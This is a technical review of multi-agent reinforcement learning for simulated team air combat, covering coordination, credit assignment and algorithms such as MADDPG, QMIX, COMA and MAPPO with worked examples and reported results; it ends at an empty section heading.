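Teams have a further advantage in combat beyond visual range, because two radars can watch more airspace than one. Toubman adds that one aircraft can track a target while the other keeps searching. A lone aircraft has to divide its radar between the two jobs. Cooperation is therefore partly about sharing information, an issue that hardly arises in a duel where both sides know everything.

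Plans for uncrewed aircraft create a more direct demand for research on teams. Pierron and Lahire cite the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft program, which aims to deploy more than a thousand autonomous drones alongside crewed fighters. Europe has similar interests. Lahire works for the French aircraft maker Dassault Aviation, and the European Union helped fund their survey through a project on standards for collaborative air combat. But the planned teams would mix crewed and uncrewed aircraft, whereas most of the research that Pierron and Lahire cover uses identical uncrewed aircraft.

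### How large the shift is

Gorton and colleagues' survey sorts the literature into 24 groups of related publications, and Pierron and Lahire's survey lists 22 individual works.

| | Gorton and colleagues | Pierron and Lahire |
|---|---|---|
| Single-agent only | 16 | 12 |
| Multi-agent only | 8 | 7 |
| Both | none listed | 3 |
| Multi-agent share of all entries | 8 of 24 (33%) | 10 of 22 (45%) |
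| Multi-agent share of reinforcement learning entries | 8 of 19 (42%) | 10 of 22 (45%) |

Most of the rise from 33% to 45% comes from a difference in scope. Pierron and Lahire cover only reinforcement learning, whereas five of the groups in the 2024 survey used other methods, such as imitating recorded pilots. All five were single-agent, and without them the share in that survey goes from 33% to 42%. The two surveys also include some of the same papers, and the papers were chosen by judgement.

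The dates in the later survey are better evidence of change. Multi-agent work accounts for 3 of its 8 entries from 2019 to 2022, 2 of 6 from 2023, and 5 of 8 from 2024 and 2025. This suggests that teams are becoming more common, although reclassifying a single paper would noticeably change these proportions. One paper that could be reclassified is a 2024 study by Piao and colleagues, which the survey's table lists as both single-agent and multi-agent but its text describes as 1v1.

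The term "multi-agent" can cover opponents as well as teammates. Gorton and colleagues use it when several agents operate and learn in the same environment, which would also describe two opponents that learn by fighting each other. Gorton and colleagues classify a 2022 paper by Zhang and colleagues as multi-agent and within visual range, while Pierron and Lahire classify it as single-agent and beyond visual range, and describe it as a study of missile duels.

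The tables also provide evidence on some of the reasons for the shift. Training was clearly important, since it was the purpose of five of the eight multi-agent groups in the 2024 survey. The link with longer ranges is weaker, and many researchers who moved to them evidently kept studying duels. Half of the multi-agent groups in the 2024 survey (4 of 8) studied BVR combat, as did half of the single-agent groups (8 of 16). In the later survey, 6 of the 10 multi-agent works and 4 of the 12 others were on BVR combat.

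Researchers who simulated more aircraft often simulated flight more simply. In the 2024 survey, five of the eight multi-agent groups simulated movement in only two dimensions, compared with four of the 16 single-agent groups and one more that did so in part of its work.

### Are duels a first step or a detour?

Gorton and colleagues end their survey by recommending that researchers prioritize beyond-visual-range (BVR) scenarios and study cooperation in more depth. They also recommend hierarchical policies, which divide a complicated task into smaller ones, and shared test environments so that results can be compared. They consider dogfighting agents impressive but "not highly relevant" to current air combat.

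There is still a good case for starting with duels. Human pilots start with them, and Gorton and colleagues consider it natural for agents to follow the same curriculum. Several studies in their survey made the task harder step by step, for example by adding opponents or making them more competitive, and found that agents learned more efficiently. A duel could be the first step.

Duels are also easier to score than team fights. Toubman and colleagues had trouble with scoring even with only two learners. They considered giving partial credit when one aircraft was lost and the other went on to win, but dropped the idea because they could not work out how to update both sets of weights correctly.

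Gorton and colleagues reply that learning to dogfight may be a large detour for agents meant for beyond-visual-range (BVR) combat, which is less acrobatic and more strategic. Time spent learning tight turns is wasted if the agent never needs them. They also think the difference in scoring is smaller than it seems, since BVR combat and dogfighting have fairly similar aims.

The detour argument is convincing for BVR teams, but it does not apply to teams that fight at close range. It is also untested. The curriculum studies show that gradually increasing difficulty helps, but they do not show that dogfighting skill carries over to BVR combat, and Gorton and colleagues cite no experiment that compares the two routes. A fair test would train two BVR teams with the same amount of computing time, start only one of them on dogfights, and compare how well they fight after training.

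## What becomes harder when several aircraft learn together

In a duel against an opponent with a fixed policy, a learning aircraft faces an ordinary Markov decision process. In a team, several agents act at once, each sees something different, and all of them may be learning. The usual model is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), which *QTRAN* (Son, Kim et al., 2019) calls the de facto standard for cooperative multi-agent tasks.

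### The decentralized decision process

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, defines the model as a list of nine items:

$$\langle \mathcal{N}, \mathcal{S}, \{\mathcal{A}_i\}, \{\mathcal{O}_i\}, T, Z, R, \gamma, b_0 \rangle$$

Suppose two blue aircraft fight two red ones, and red follows a fixed policy.

- $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of agents, here the two blue aircraft. Red is part of the environment.
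- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states. A state includes the position, motion and remaining weapons of all four aircraft.
- $\mathcal{A}_i$ is the set of actions open to aircraft $i$. The actions of all the agents at one step form a joint action $a$.
- $\mathcal{O}_i$ is the set of observations that aircraft $i$ can receive.
- $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that joint action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$.
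- $Z(o \mid s', a)$ is the probability that the aircraft then receive the observations $o = (o_1, o_2)$.
- $R$ is the reward, a single number that goes to every member of the team.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $b_0$ gives the probabilities of the starting states.

Each aircraft has a policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$, where $h_i$ is the history of its own observations and actions. The aim is to find the set of policies that maximizes the team's expected discounted return.

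A single agent with a limited view can replace its history of observations and actions with a belief, a probability for each possible state. The problem is harder for a team because each member must also predict its teammates, whose next actions depend on histories it has never seen. Garrido-Merchán notes that in general no finite summary can replace these histories.

Even tiny cases have many solutions to compare. With two possible observations per step, an aircraft that acts three times needs an action for 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 different situations. If it has two actions to choose from, it has $2^7 = 128$ possible policies, and two aircraft have $128^2 = 16{,}384$ pairs of policies. A fourth step raises the number of pairs to about 1.07 billion. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) proves that the finite-horizon problem is NEXP-complete for two or more agents,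 which rules out any algorithm that solves every case in polynomial time. The proof concerns the worst case and the best possible policy, but air combat researchers accept policies that are good enough.

Acting on private information also carries a risk, as one of Garrido-Merchán's examples shows. A victim is behind one of two doors, and each of two rescuers gets a private signal that is right 80% of the time. The team scores 10 if both enter the correct door and −10 if both enter the wrong one. If the team loses 2 points for splitting up, both rescuers should follow their signals, for an average score of 5.36. If it loses 20, following the same signals averages −0.4, and the rescuers do better by ignoring them and always entering the same door, which averages 0. An aircraft may therefore be right to ignore its own radar picture to stay predictable.

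Some air combat papers use the term Dec-POMDP loosely. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) and *DRG-MAPPO* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) both formulate their problems as Dec-POMDPs but give each aircraft its own reward. By Garrido-Merchán's definition, separate rewards make the problem a partially observable stochastic game, which is more general. There is always a best result for the team when all aircraft share one reward, but when each has its own, a change that helps one may hurt another.

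### The number of joint actions

Li and colleagues give each aircraft ten commands, such as turning left, climbing or launching a missile. Two aircraft then have $10^2 = 100$ joint actions, and four have $10^4 = 10{,}000$. Sun and Tan's interface has 15 settings for heading, 15 for altitude, 9 for speed and 2 for whether to fire, which gives one aircraft 4,050 commands and two aircraft about 16.4 million joint actions. Four aircraft have about 270 trillion, and a program that checked a million per second would need more than eight years to check them all.

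If each aircraft chooses its command separately, the numbers of options add instead of multiplying. Four aircraft with ten commands each then need 40 probabilities instead of 10,000. Similarly, if a single aircraft chooses its heading, altitude, speed and whether to fire separately, it needs 15 + 15 + 9 + 2 = 41 probabilities instead of 4,050.

Separate choices limit what a team can do. If each aircraft draws its action independently, the team cannot follow a policy such as "half of the time we both go left, and otherwise we both go right", because one aircraft will often go left while the other goes right.

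### Choosing targets without agreeing first

Target allocation is the most familiar case of this problem. Suppose a lead and a wingman each choose one of two red aircraft, A or B, at the same time, without communicating. In this invented example, the team's payoff is 10 if it covers both opponents and 2 if it leaves one free.

| | Wingman takes A | Wingman takes B |
|---|---|---|
| Lead takes A | 2 | 10 |
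| Lead takes B | 10 | 2 |

If both choose at random, they split up half the time and average 6, whereas a coordinated split earns 10 every time. Larger teams are less likely to cover every target by chance. Four aircraft choosing at random among four targets do so with probability $4!/4^4$, or about 9%.

Many programs, including those of Li and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, use one policy network for the whole team, which speeds up training. If the lead and wingman also receive identical observations, both choose A with the same probability $p$. They then split up with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most one half, so training cannot raise their average above 6. To do better, the network needs an input that distinguishes the two aircraft, such as a number, a role or a difference in position.

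Position often determines which aircraft attacks which opponent. If the two teams meet side by side and each aircraft goes for the nearest opponent, teammates end up with different targets. The rule fails when two teammates have the same nearest opponent. Li and colleagues' agents observe 19 numbers: eight about the aircraft itself, six about the nearest enemy and five about the nearest incoming missile. None describes a teammate, so an aircraft cannot tell from them whether its partner is already after the same enemy. Liu and colleagues include teammates in the observation, and they attribute "role confusion" and unclear task allocation to policies without explicit roles.

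The difficulty exists even though both aircraft have the same goal. The table has two equally good solutions, but the result is bad if each aircraft follows a different one. The survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls this miscoordination. Garrido-Merchán points out that agents generally cannot each pick their part of a best joint action without a shared convention or a shared random seed. In a human flight, the convention is that the lead decides.

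Training can also produce a convention, but an arbitrary one. One training run might end with the lead taking A, another with the lead taking B, and both teams would score 10. If the lead from one run flies with the wingman from the other, they choose the same target and score 2. Garrido-Merchán therefore recommends testing agents with partners from other runs, which researchers call cross-play. Such testing matters for any aircraft meant to fly with unfamiliar teammates, including human ones.

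Some simulators remove the problem of deciding which aircraft should attack which target. In Sun and Tan's standard interface, the policy decides when to fire, and the simulator picks the target from those the aircraft is tracking. A team trained this way may win fights without having learned to allocate targets.

### When cooperation is risky

Teams can also fail to learn a plan that has only one best solution. Son and colleagues use a game in which two agents each have three actions and receive the same payoff:

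| | Commit | Hold back (B) | Hold back (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Commit** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **Hold back (B)** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **Hold back (C)** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

For a pair of aircraft, committing could mean turning in to attack, which works if both do it but exposes an aircraft that does it alone.

At the start of training the partner acts more or less at random, so it commits a third of the time. Against such a partner, the two kinds of action average

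$$\text{commit: } \frac{8 - 12 - 12}{3} \approx -5.3, \qquad \text{hold back: } \frac{-12 + 0 + 0}{3} = -4$$

Holding back looks better, so each agent commits less often, which makes committing look even worse to the other. They end up with 0 instead of 8. If $q$ is the probability that the partner commits, committing is the better choice only when $8q - 12(1-q) > -12q$, or when $q$ is above 37.5%. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives a threshold of 40% for a similar game with payoffs of 3 and −6. A partner that acts at random commits slightly too rarely to meet either threshold. If only one of ten commands counted as committing, it would commit just 10% of the time, far below both.

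Researchers call this effect relative overgeneralization. An agent judges each action by its average payoff over everything the partner might do, so the action that depends most on the partner gets a low value. Further training does not fix this, because once both agents hold back, an agent that commits alone gets −12, and neither can improve by changing only its own policy. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. A team's best joint policy is always a Nash equilibrium, but a poor joint policy can be too.

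Son and colleagues found the same behaviour in a larger task. Predators on a grid earned 1 point when at least two caught a prey together, and were penalised when one caught it alone. With four predators and the larger penalties, agents trained with VDN and QMIX, two methods that build the team's value from each agent's own value, learned to run away from the prey. Son and colleagues' own method learned to catch the prey in most settings, but one of its two versions failed at the highest penalty. The task has little in common with flying, but it shows that a team can learn to avoid its goal when a failed joint attempt is penalised heavily enough.

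Some learning rules counter the effect by raising an estimate quickly after a good result and lowering it slowly after a bad one, or by leaving out some of the worst results. This optimism is risky in aviation, because the bad results may come from real dangers rather than an untrained partner's mistakes.

### Partners that keep changing

The value of committing in the game above depends on $q$, the probability that the partner commits, which changes during training. Committing is worth −5.3 with a random partner, −11 with one that commits 5% of the time and 6 with one that commits 90% of the time. The situation and the action are the same in all three cases, so the rules of the environment appear to the learner to keep changing.

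When several aircraft learn together, each one's learning problem becomes non-stationary. Garrido-Merchán shows that an agent whose teammates have fixed policies faces an ordinary Markov decision process, with the teammates' behaviour averaged into the transition function $T$ and the reward function $R$. Standard learning methods then work as they do in a duel. When the teammates learn too, $T$ and $R$ change with every update, and the usual convergence guarantees no longer hold. Old experience also becomes misleading, because it records what happened when the teammates followed earlier policies. PPO avoids most of this second problem by discarding its data after each round, but it then needs more simulated fights.

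How much this matters varies with the task. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a grid game in which independent learners converged in 20% of trials, while learners that also took the other players' interests into account converged in all of them. Toubman's pairs did better when only the lead learned, perhaps because the lead's partner was no longer changing, but that arrangement also changed who gave the orders.

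Freezing the policies of all but one aircraft makes the problem stationary again, but the frozen aircraft cannot adapt to what the learner discovers. Most later methods instead train with a critic that receives every aircraft's actions as input. This helps account for why the same action now has a different result, although the policies the critic evaluates are still changing.

### Who earned the result?

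*Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems* (2025), by Saleh Abadi and Soh, divides credit assignment into two problems, linking a result to earlier actions and linking it to particular agents. The first already arises in one-on-one dogfighting, and the second is added when aircraft learn as a team.

A shared reward does not answer that question. If three aircraft fight well and a fourth circles uselessly, a win rewards all four, and training makes useless circling more likely. A **difference reward** compares the team's result with what the team would have achieved if one agent had done something neutral instead:

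$$D_i = R(a) - R(c_i, a_{-i})$$

Here $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of the other agents and $c_i$ for the neutral action. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, three agents together produce 14. Without agent 1 the other two would produce 8, without agent 2 also 8, and without agent 3 they would produce 11. The difference rewards are therefore

$$D_1 = 14 - 8 = 6, \qquad D_2 = 14 - 8 = 6, \qquad D_3 = 14 - 11 = 3$$

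Agent 3 gets half as much credit as the others, and an agent that contributed nothing would get 0. A shared reward would give each of the three agents 14.

The three rewards add up to 15, one more than the team produced, because they count some of the benefit of working together more than once. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, corrects this by averaging an agent's contribution over every group it could join. It gives 5.67, 5.67 and 2.67, which add up to 14. But the calculation covers $2^{n-1}$ groups for each of $n$ agents, or eight per agent in a team of four. In air combat, even a difference reward takes a lot of work to measure directly, because it means flying the fight again with one aircraft doing something else, so learning methods usually estimate it.

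Better credit assignment does not remove the risk in the three-action game. With holding back as the neutral action, committing earns a difference reward of 8 − (−12) = 20 if the partner commits and −12 if it does not. Against a random partner, committing averages about −1.3 and holding back earns 0, so holding back is still better by the same margin as before. Garrido-Merchán proves that, in general, difference rewards do not change which action is better for an agent, given what the others do.

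Rewarding each aircraft for its own behaviour is simpler, and most air combat programs do it to some extent. Liu and colleagues combine a team reward for wins, kills and losses with individual rewards for pointing at an enemy and avoiding missiles. The individual rewards are easy to trace to one aircraft, but they can conflict with the team's goals. A free fighter that guards its partner may earn little of the pointing reward because it spends most of the fight not pointing at an enemy.

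### Late results

The delay between firing a missile and seeing the result makes it harder to tell which decisions helped. In Sun and Tan's test case, a missile takes 70 to 90 steps to arrive. A team of four makes 280 to 360 decisions in that time, and any of them might have helped. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the result also keeps only 40% to 50% of its weight when it is credited to the decision to fire.

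The reward for the final result comes even later. Li and colleagues give 1,000 points for a win and −1,000 for a defeat, but only at the end of the fight, so they add shaped rewards at every step, with points for aiming at a nearby enemy and penalties for being close to an incoming missile. After weighting, a win is worth 300 points and one step of perfect pointing at most 0.4, so it takes at least 750 such steps to match a win, before discounting. The result therefore dominates in a short fight, but the smaller rewards still shape most of what an untrained team learns, because they are the only ones it receives before the fight ends.

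### Teams that shrink

If a program ends an aircraft's record when the aircraft is shot down, the aircraft cannot learn from what its teammates go on to achieve. Cohen, Teng and colleagues (2021) named this the posthumous credit assignment problem in *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*.

An invented example shows how it distorts learning. An aircraft draws two opponents away from its partner and is lost, for a penalty of 1. Seventy steps later the partner wins the fight, which earns the team 10. If the record stops at the loss, the manoeuvre has a return of −1. If it continues to the end, the return with $\gamma = 0.99$ is

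$$-1 + 0.99^{70} \times 10 \approx 3.9$$

The aircraft learns never to take such a risk under the first version, but learns that the risk was worthwhile under the second. Which lesson is right depends on how much the designer values an aircraft, especially if it carries a pilot.

The usual solution is an absorbing state, in which the lost aircraft stays in the data as a placeholder that can do nothing but still receives the team's rewards. Cohen and colleagues found that placeholders make learning harder. In a simple test, a neural network had to average up to ten numbers, with placeholders for any that were missing. The more placeholders there could be, the more examples it needed. A network with an attention mechanism, which processed only the numbers present, learned faster and coped better with variation in how many there were.

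The placeholder must also be distinguishable from a real observation. Sun and Tan fill the rows of absent aircraft with zeros, but a zero could be a real measurement, so each row includes a marker for whether its contents are valid.

A shrinking team needs new tactics as well. If a pair has learned that the lead attacks while the wingman guards, losing the lead leaves the wingman with nobody to guard. A team of four has 15 possible combinations of survivors, and some come up less often in training than others. Saleh Abadi and Soh tested learning methods in a small firefighting simulation where agents could leave to recharge, fires could appear and equipment could wear out. They report unstable training and clearly worse performance under these changes. Unlike destroyed aircraft, the missing agents in their simulation come back.

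### Teammates and opponents

The difficulties described so far arise among agents with a shared goal. Opposing teams have conflicting goals, which changes what counts as a good policy. Against a fixed opponent, the best policy is the one with the highest return. But if the opponent can adapt, a policy that earns a high return against its current behavior may be easy to exploit.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a red team attacks from high altitude 75% of the time and from low altitude otherwise, and blue wins if it has prepared for the right attack. Blue's best reply is to always prepare for a high attack, which wins 75% of fights. But a red team that notices this can switch to low attacks and win every time. If blue prepares for high attacks half the time and low attacks half the time, it wins only 50% of fights against the original opponent, but no opponent can make it win less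 often than that.

Garrido-Merchán stresses that a win rate against the training opponent therefore describes a pair of teams and is little evidence of how good either one is alone. In one of his examples, a player earns a return of 6.71 against a particular opponent, although the most it could guarantee against a perfect one is 4.74. He recommends training a new opponent specifically to beat the finished policy and measuring how far the return falls. Li and colleagues name overfitting to fixed opponents as one of three main problems in applying multi-agent learning to air combat, and train against a growing pool of opponents to reduce it.

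Being unpredictable is also harder for a team than for a single aircraft. Suppose blue consists of two aircraft that prepare separately, and it wins only if both have prepared for the right attack. If each flips its own coin, both are ready for a high attack in a quarter of the fights and for a low one in another quarter. In the other half, they prepare for different attacks and lose whatever red does. Blue's guaranteed win rate falls from 50% to 25%, and no other way of choosing independently does better. If the two aircraft share the result of a single coin flip before the fight, the guarantee returns to 50%.

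## First deep-learning methods for teams, from 2020

Around 2020, air combat researchers began training teams with deep reinforcement learning. They mostly adopted general-purpose algorithms, which differ mainly in how much team members share during training. These range from algorithms in which each aircraft learns alone to ones in which the whole team trains a single policy and a single critic.

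### Independent learners

The simplest approach runs a single-agent algorithm separately for each aircraft and treats the teammates as part of the environment. Independent PPO uses PPO, and independent Q-learning uses an action-value function, $Q(s,a)$, the return an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy.

Independent learning avoids the explosion of joint actions. Pierron and Lahire describe it as simple and scalable but warn that it can become unstable when agents depend closely on each other. It does not address non-stationarity, which is a bigger problem for algorithms that reuse old experience, such as Q-learning and soft actor-critic. Li, Luo and Duan still chose an independent version of soft actor-critic for cooperating aircraft, partly to make it scale better, in *Independent Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV Cooperative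 Air Combat Maneuvering*.

Liu and colleagues compared methods for 2v2 beyond-visual-range combat and found that independent PPO had the lowest average reward, which they attribute to severe non-stationarity.

### MADDPG and the central critic

A simulator contains the position and action of every aircraft, so a training program can easily use them. Centralized training with decentralized execution (CTDE) gives the critic information about the whole team, while each actor receives only what its own aircraft will observe in flight. The critic is used only during training, so a real aircraft doesn't need the extra information.

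MADDPG, short for multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient, applies this idea to DDPG, a single-agent method for continuous controls such as thrust and roll rate. In DDPG, the actor outputs one definite action instead of probabilities. The critic estimates $Q(s,a)$, and training shifts the actor's output in whichever direction raises that estimate. MADDPG gives each agent $i$ its own actor $\mu_i$ and its own critic, which also takes the other agents' actions as input:

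$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_{\theta_i}\mu_i(o_i)\;\nabla_{a_i} Q_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_N)\Big|_{a_i=\mu_i(o_i)}\right]$$

This reduces non-stationarity. In the three-action game, where committing scores 8 if both aircraft do it and −12 if only one does, the average value of committing kept changing with the partner's behavior. A critic that receives both actions can learn the 8 and the −12 separately, and neither number changes during training. In a longer fight, some non-stationarity remains because the values still depend on what the teammates do next.

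MADDPG does not make risky cooperation easier to find. If the partner currently holds back, the critic correctly estimates −12 for committing, and the actor learns to hold back too. Each critic also grows with the team because it needs inputs for every aircraft.

### Two cooperating aircraft in a Swedish simulator

*Agent Coordination in Air Combat Simulation using Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Källström and Heintz, 2020) compared MADDPG with ordinary DDPG in a simulator from an operational pilot-training system. In the scenario, which had no enemy aircraft, a strike aircraft flew to a defended target while an escort jammed the defender's radar. Jamming worked best when the escort, the strike aircraft and the target were in line, so the pair had to balance getting into line against advancing on the target.

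The reward combined a time penalty, a safety score for formation and alignment, and a bonus for getting closer to the target:

$$r_t = \theta\, r_{\text{time}} + (1-\theta)\, r_{\text{safe}} + r_{\text{tgt}}$$

Källström and Heintz drew the weight $\theta$ at random between 0.2 and 0.8 before each training episode and gave it to the policy as an input. After training, an instructor could adjust $\theta$ to get a cautious or a hasty pair.

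Over five training runs, MADDPG's rewards levelled off after about 10,000 episodes, while DDPG needed more than 40,000 to reach similar rewards and dipped again towards the end. Raising the weight $\theta$ from 0.2 to 0.8 improved the time score of MADDPG pairs by 57 points, compared with 9 for DDPG pairs. In one example, the cautious setting took 179 seconds and the hasty one 141.

At $\theta = 0.2$, the average safety score was −358 for MADDPG and −507 for DDPG, but the standard deviations were 271 and 349, so the difference in learning speed is the firmer result. The researchers had also specified the formation, placing the escort's reference point 5 km behind the strike aircraft and including its position in the observations, so the pair learned when to form up but not which formation to use.

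### MADDPG in duels

Some of the first air combat work with MADDPG did not involve teams. *Maneuver Strategy Generation of UCAV for within Visual Range Air Combat* (Kong, Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2020) used it for a gun duel between two opposing agents. MADDPG allows this because each agent has its own critic and can have its own reward. Each actor received 18 numbers describing both aircraft and their relative position, and each critic received the same 18 plus two control values from each side.

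An aircraft earned 1 point per second for holding a firing position behind its opponent and lost 1 for being in front of one. Holding the firing position for five seconds in a row won the fight. Plain MADDPG learned nothing useful from this reward, and its average score stayed around zero. It learned once the researchers added shaped rewards for angle, distance and speed. They also gave one aircraft more thrust and a faster roll during training, because two equal aircraft could chase each other's tails endlessly.

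A third version also predicted the opponent's position, assuming that the opponent would adjust its controls in the direction that most reduced the critic's estimate. In 100 fights from each starting position, this version beat the one with shaped rewards alone in 79% and 75% of fights from two even positions, 99% from an advantage and 63% from a disadvantage. The prediction requires the critic during the fight, so this version gives up one of the benefits of CTDE.

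A conference paper from the same month, *Air Combat Strategies Generation of CGF Based on MADDPG and Reward Shaping* (2020), reports better results with MADDPG than with DDPG, again in a two-player game. By October, Kong, Zhou and colleagues had moved to a "robust" algorithm in *Air combat autonomous maneuver decision for one-on-one within visual range engagement* (2020) because of MADDPG's shortcomings in strongly competitive settings. These studies provide evidence about changing opponents and rare rewards, but they do not show whether MADDPG teaches aircraft to cooperate.

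In *Multi aircraft collaborative beyond-visual-range air combat decision-making*, Wang, Gong and colleagues applied it to teams. They added an LSTM, a network that carries information from one step to the next, which can help when an opponent drops out of view.

### Value decomposition and QMIX

Value decomposition starts from a single team value, $Q_{\text{tot}}$, and builds it from a separate value $Q_i$ for each aircraft. The purpose is to let each aircraft choose alone and still arrive at the best joint action. With $\tau_i$ for the history of aircraft $i$ and $u_i$ for its action, Son and colleagues write this requirement as

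$$\arg\max_{u} Q_{\text{tot}}(\tau, u) = \Big(\arg\max_{u_1} Q_1(\tau_1,u_1),\; \dots,\; \arg\max_{u_N} Q_N(\tau_N,u_N)\Big)$$

Each aircraft then compares only its own actions. Value decomposition networks (VDN) meet the requirement by adding up the individual values. QMIX combines them with a mixing network that can take more complicated forms, as long as raising one aircraft's value never lowers the team's:

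$$\frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every aircraft } i$$

Training compares $Q_{\text{tot}}$ with the team's actual results and passes the error back through the mixing network to the individual values. This makes credit assignment easier. If a team does equally well whatever its fourth aircraft does, the best fit gives all of that aircraft's actions the same value, so it gets no extra credit for useless circling. The aircraft do not need the mixing network in flight.

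Because of its monotonicity rule, QMIX cannot represent the three-action game. If it gives committing at least as high an individual value as holding back, then committing must be at least as good for the team whatever the partner does. But when the partner holds back, the team's payoff is −12 for committing and 0 for holding back. If QMIX instead gives committing the lower value, then committing can never be better for the team. But when the partner commits, the payoff is 8 for committing and −12 for holding back.

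The table shows the closest fits, by squared error, when both aircraft try all their actions equally often. The QMIX fit is for the case where holding back has the higher individual value.

| | True payoff | VDN | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both commit | 8 | −6.2 | −8 |
| One commits | −12 | −4.9 | −8 |
| Both hold back | 0 | −3.6 | 0 |

Both methods then have both aircraft hold back. QMIX could still pick the right action if it ranked committing above holding back, with a value of 8 for committing together and −6 for everything else. But once both aircraft mostly hold back, most of the data come from pairs of actions that earned 0, and assigning them −6 fits the data poorly. In Son and colleagues' experiment, VDN and QMIX failed to find the best joint action, while their own method, QTRAN, found it. QTRAN learns an unrestricted team value alongside the sum of individual values and requires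 only that the two have the same best action.

VDN and QMIX also need a limited list of actions, so they suit tactical commands better than continuous stick control. Air combat researchers often gave them help at the start of training. *UAV Cooperative Air Combat Maneuvering Confrontation Based on Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* combines VDN with expert experience for short-range team combat, and *Autonomous Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning in Multi-UAV Air Combat* gives QMIX a tutor that helps select the first actions.

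### Counterfactual credit

COMA, or counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, trains separate actors with a joint critic and tackles credit assignment directly. It compares the action an aircraft took with the average over the actions it might have taken, while keeping the teammates' actions fixed:

$$A_i = Q(s, u) - \sum_{u_i'} \pi_i(u_i' \mid \tau_i)\, Q\big(s, (u_{-i}, u_i')\big)$$

Here $u_{-i}$ stands for the teammates' actions. The idea resembles a difference reward, but the critic estimates the value of alternative actions, so the engagement doesn't have to be rerun. An aircraft whose choice makes no difference gets an advantage of zero even when the team wins.

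COMA's estimates depend on the accuracy of its critic, which must evaluate many combinations of actions that the team has rarely tried. COMA can also still fail to learn risky cooperation. If both aircraft in the three-action game choose at random, committing has an average advantage of −0.9 and holding back has one of +0.4, so training pushes both towards holding back.

### MAPPO and shared networks

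Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) keeps PPO's clipped updates and adds a central critic $V(s)$, which estimates the team's prospects from the full state. In the usual version, all the aircraft share one actor network, so a 4v4 fight provides four sets of experience for the same policy, and the number of weights to train doesn't grow with the team. Liu and colleagues add an input that identifies each aircraft, so the shared network can treat them differently.

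The critic's estimates go into the advantage as follows:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^k \delta_{t+k}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Each $\delta_t$ measures how much better or worse a step went than the critic predicted. The setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, determines how much later values of $\delta_t$ count towards earlier actions. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, a common choice, a $\delta_t$ from 70 steps later keeps only about 1.4% of its weight. If a missile takes 70 steps to arrive, the decision to fire gets almost no credit unless the critic learns to assign a high value to a promising shot soon after launch.

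A critic with the full state makes this easier because it can account for an enemy that the aircraft cannot see. PPO also discards old data, which limits the problems caused by teammates' changing policies. But MAPPO does little to assign credit within the team. If all the aircraft share one reward, they all get the same advantage estimate, so a good shot by the lead can also reinforce a mistake by the wingman. Over many fights such errors tend to cancel out, but the noise slows learning.

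*A Multi-UCAV Cooperative Decision-Making Method Based on an MAPPO Algorithm* applied MAPPO to teams in beyond-visual-range (BVR) combat, with the aircraft choosing from a library of manoeuvres.

### Larger teams and modified algorithms

Wang and Wang (2024), in *Enhancing multi-UAV air combat decision making via hierarchical reinforcement learning*, compared several of these algorithms in 4v4 and 8v8 fights. The teams started about 8 km apart with radar that reached only 1.8 km, so they had to find each other first. Teammates shared what they detected.

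The researchers changed QMIX by training one network for flying and another for choosing whether and whom to attack. Despite the paper's title, neither network gives orders to the other. Each time the team shot down an enemy, the researchers also saved a copy of the fight's record up to that moment as an extra training example.

Each trained team then flew 100 rounds of 500 fights. The table gives the average share of fights won, with the standard deviation, and the average share of the team's own aircraft lost.

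| | 4v4 wins | 4v4 losses | 8v8 wins | 8v8 losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified QMIX | 64.7% ± 3.6 | 69.5% | 82.9% ± 4.1 | 65.5% |
| QMIX | 58.8% ± 10.3 | 72.5% | 81.8% ± 4.3 | 68.3% |
| VDN | 61.2% ± 3.2 | 75.9% | 73.0% ± 3.4 | 69.0% |
| COMA | 51.6% ± 2.8 | 80.9% | 44.2% ± 4.8 | 72.3% |

COMA came last at both team sizes, although it has the most explicit method for assigning credit. The changes to QMIX helped in 4v4, mainly by making the results steadier, but hardly mattered in 8v8. When Wang and Wang added errors to the information about enemy missiles, plain QMIX won slightly more of the 8v8 fights than their modified version, 71.2% against 70.9%. They still conclude that their method did better.

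In their ablation, the version without the extra records learned fastest, yet they conclude that the extra records speed up learning. The result can instead be read as support for the separate networks for flying and attacking. They do not specify the opposing team's policy, so the figures rank the four methods but give little indication of how strong any of them is.

Zheng, Xin and colleagues (2024) adapted PPO in *Mean policy-based proximal policy optimization for maneuvering decision in multi-UAV air combat*. They argue that CTDE usually centralises the evaluation of a policy but not its improvement. During training, their method also accounts for neighbouring aircraft when it updates the policy, treating them as one average neighbour. Three teammates with ten commands each have 1,000 joint actions, but their average policy consists of ten probabilities. They report better cooperation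 in simulation.

But an average can leave out which neighbour does what. If one neighbour always turns left and another always turns right, the average is the same as for two neighbours that each choose a direction at random. The missing information may matter little in a large swarm but a great deal in a flight of four with distinct roles.

### What shaped rewards gain and what they distort

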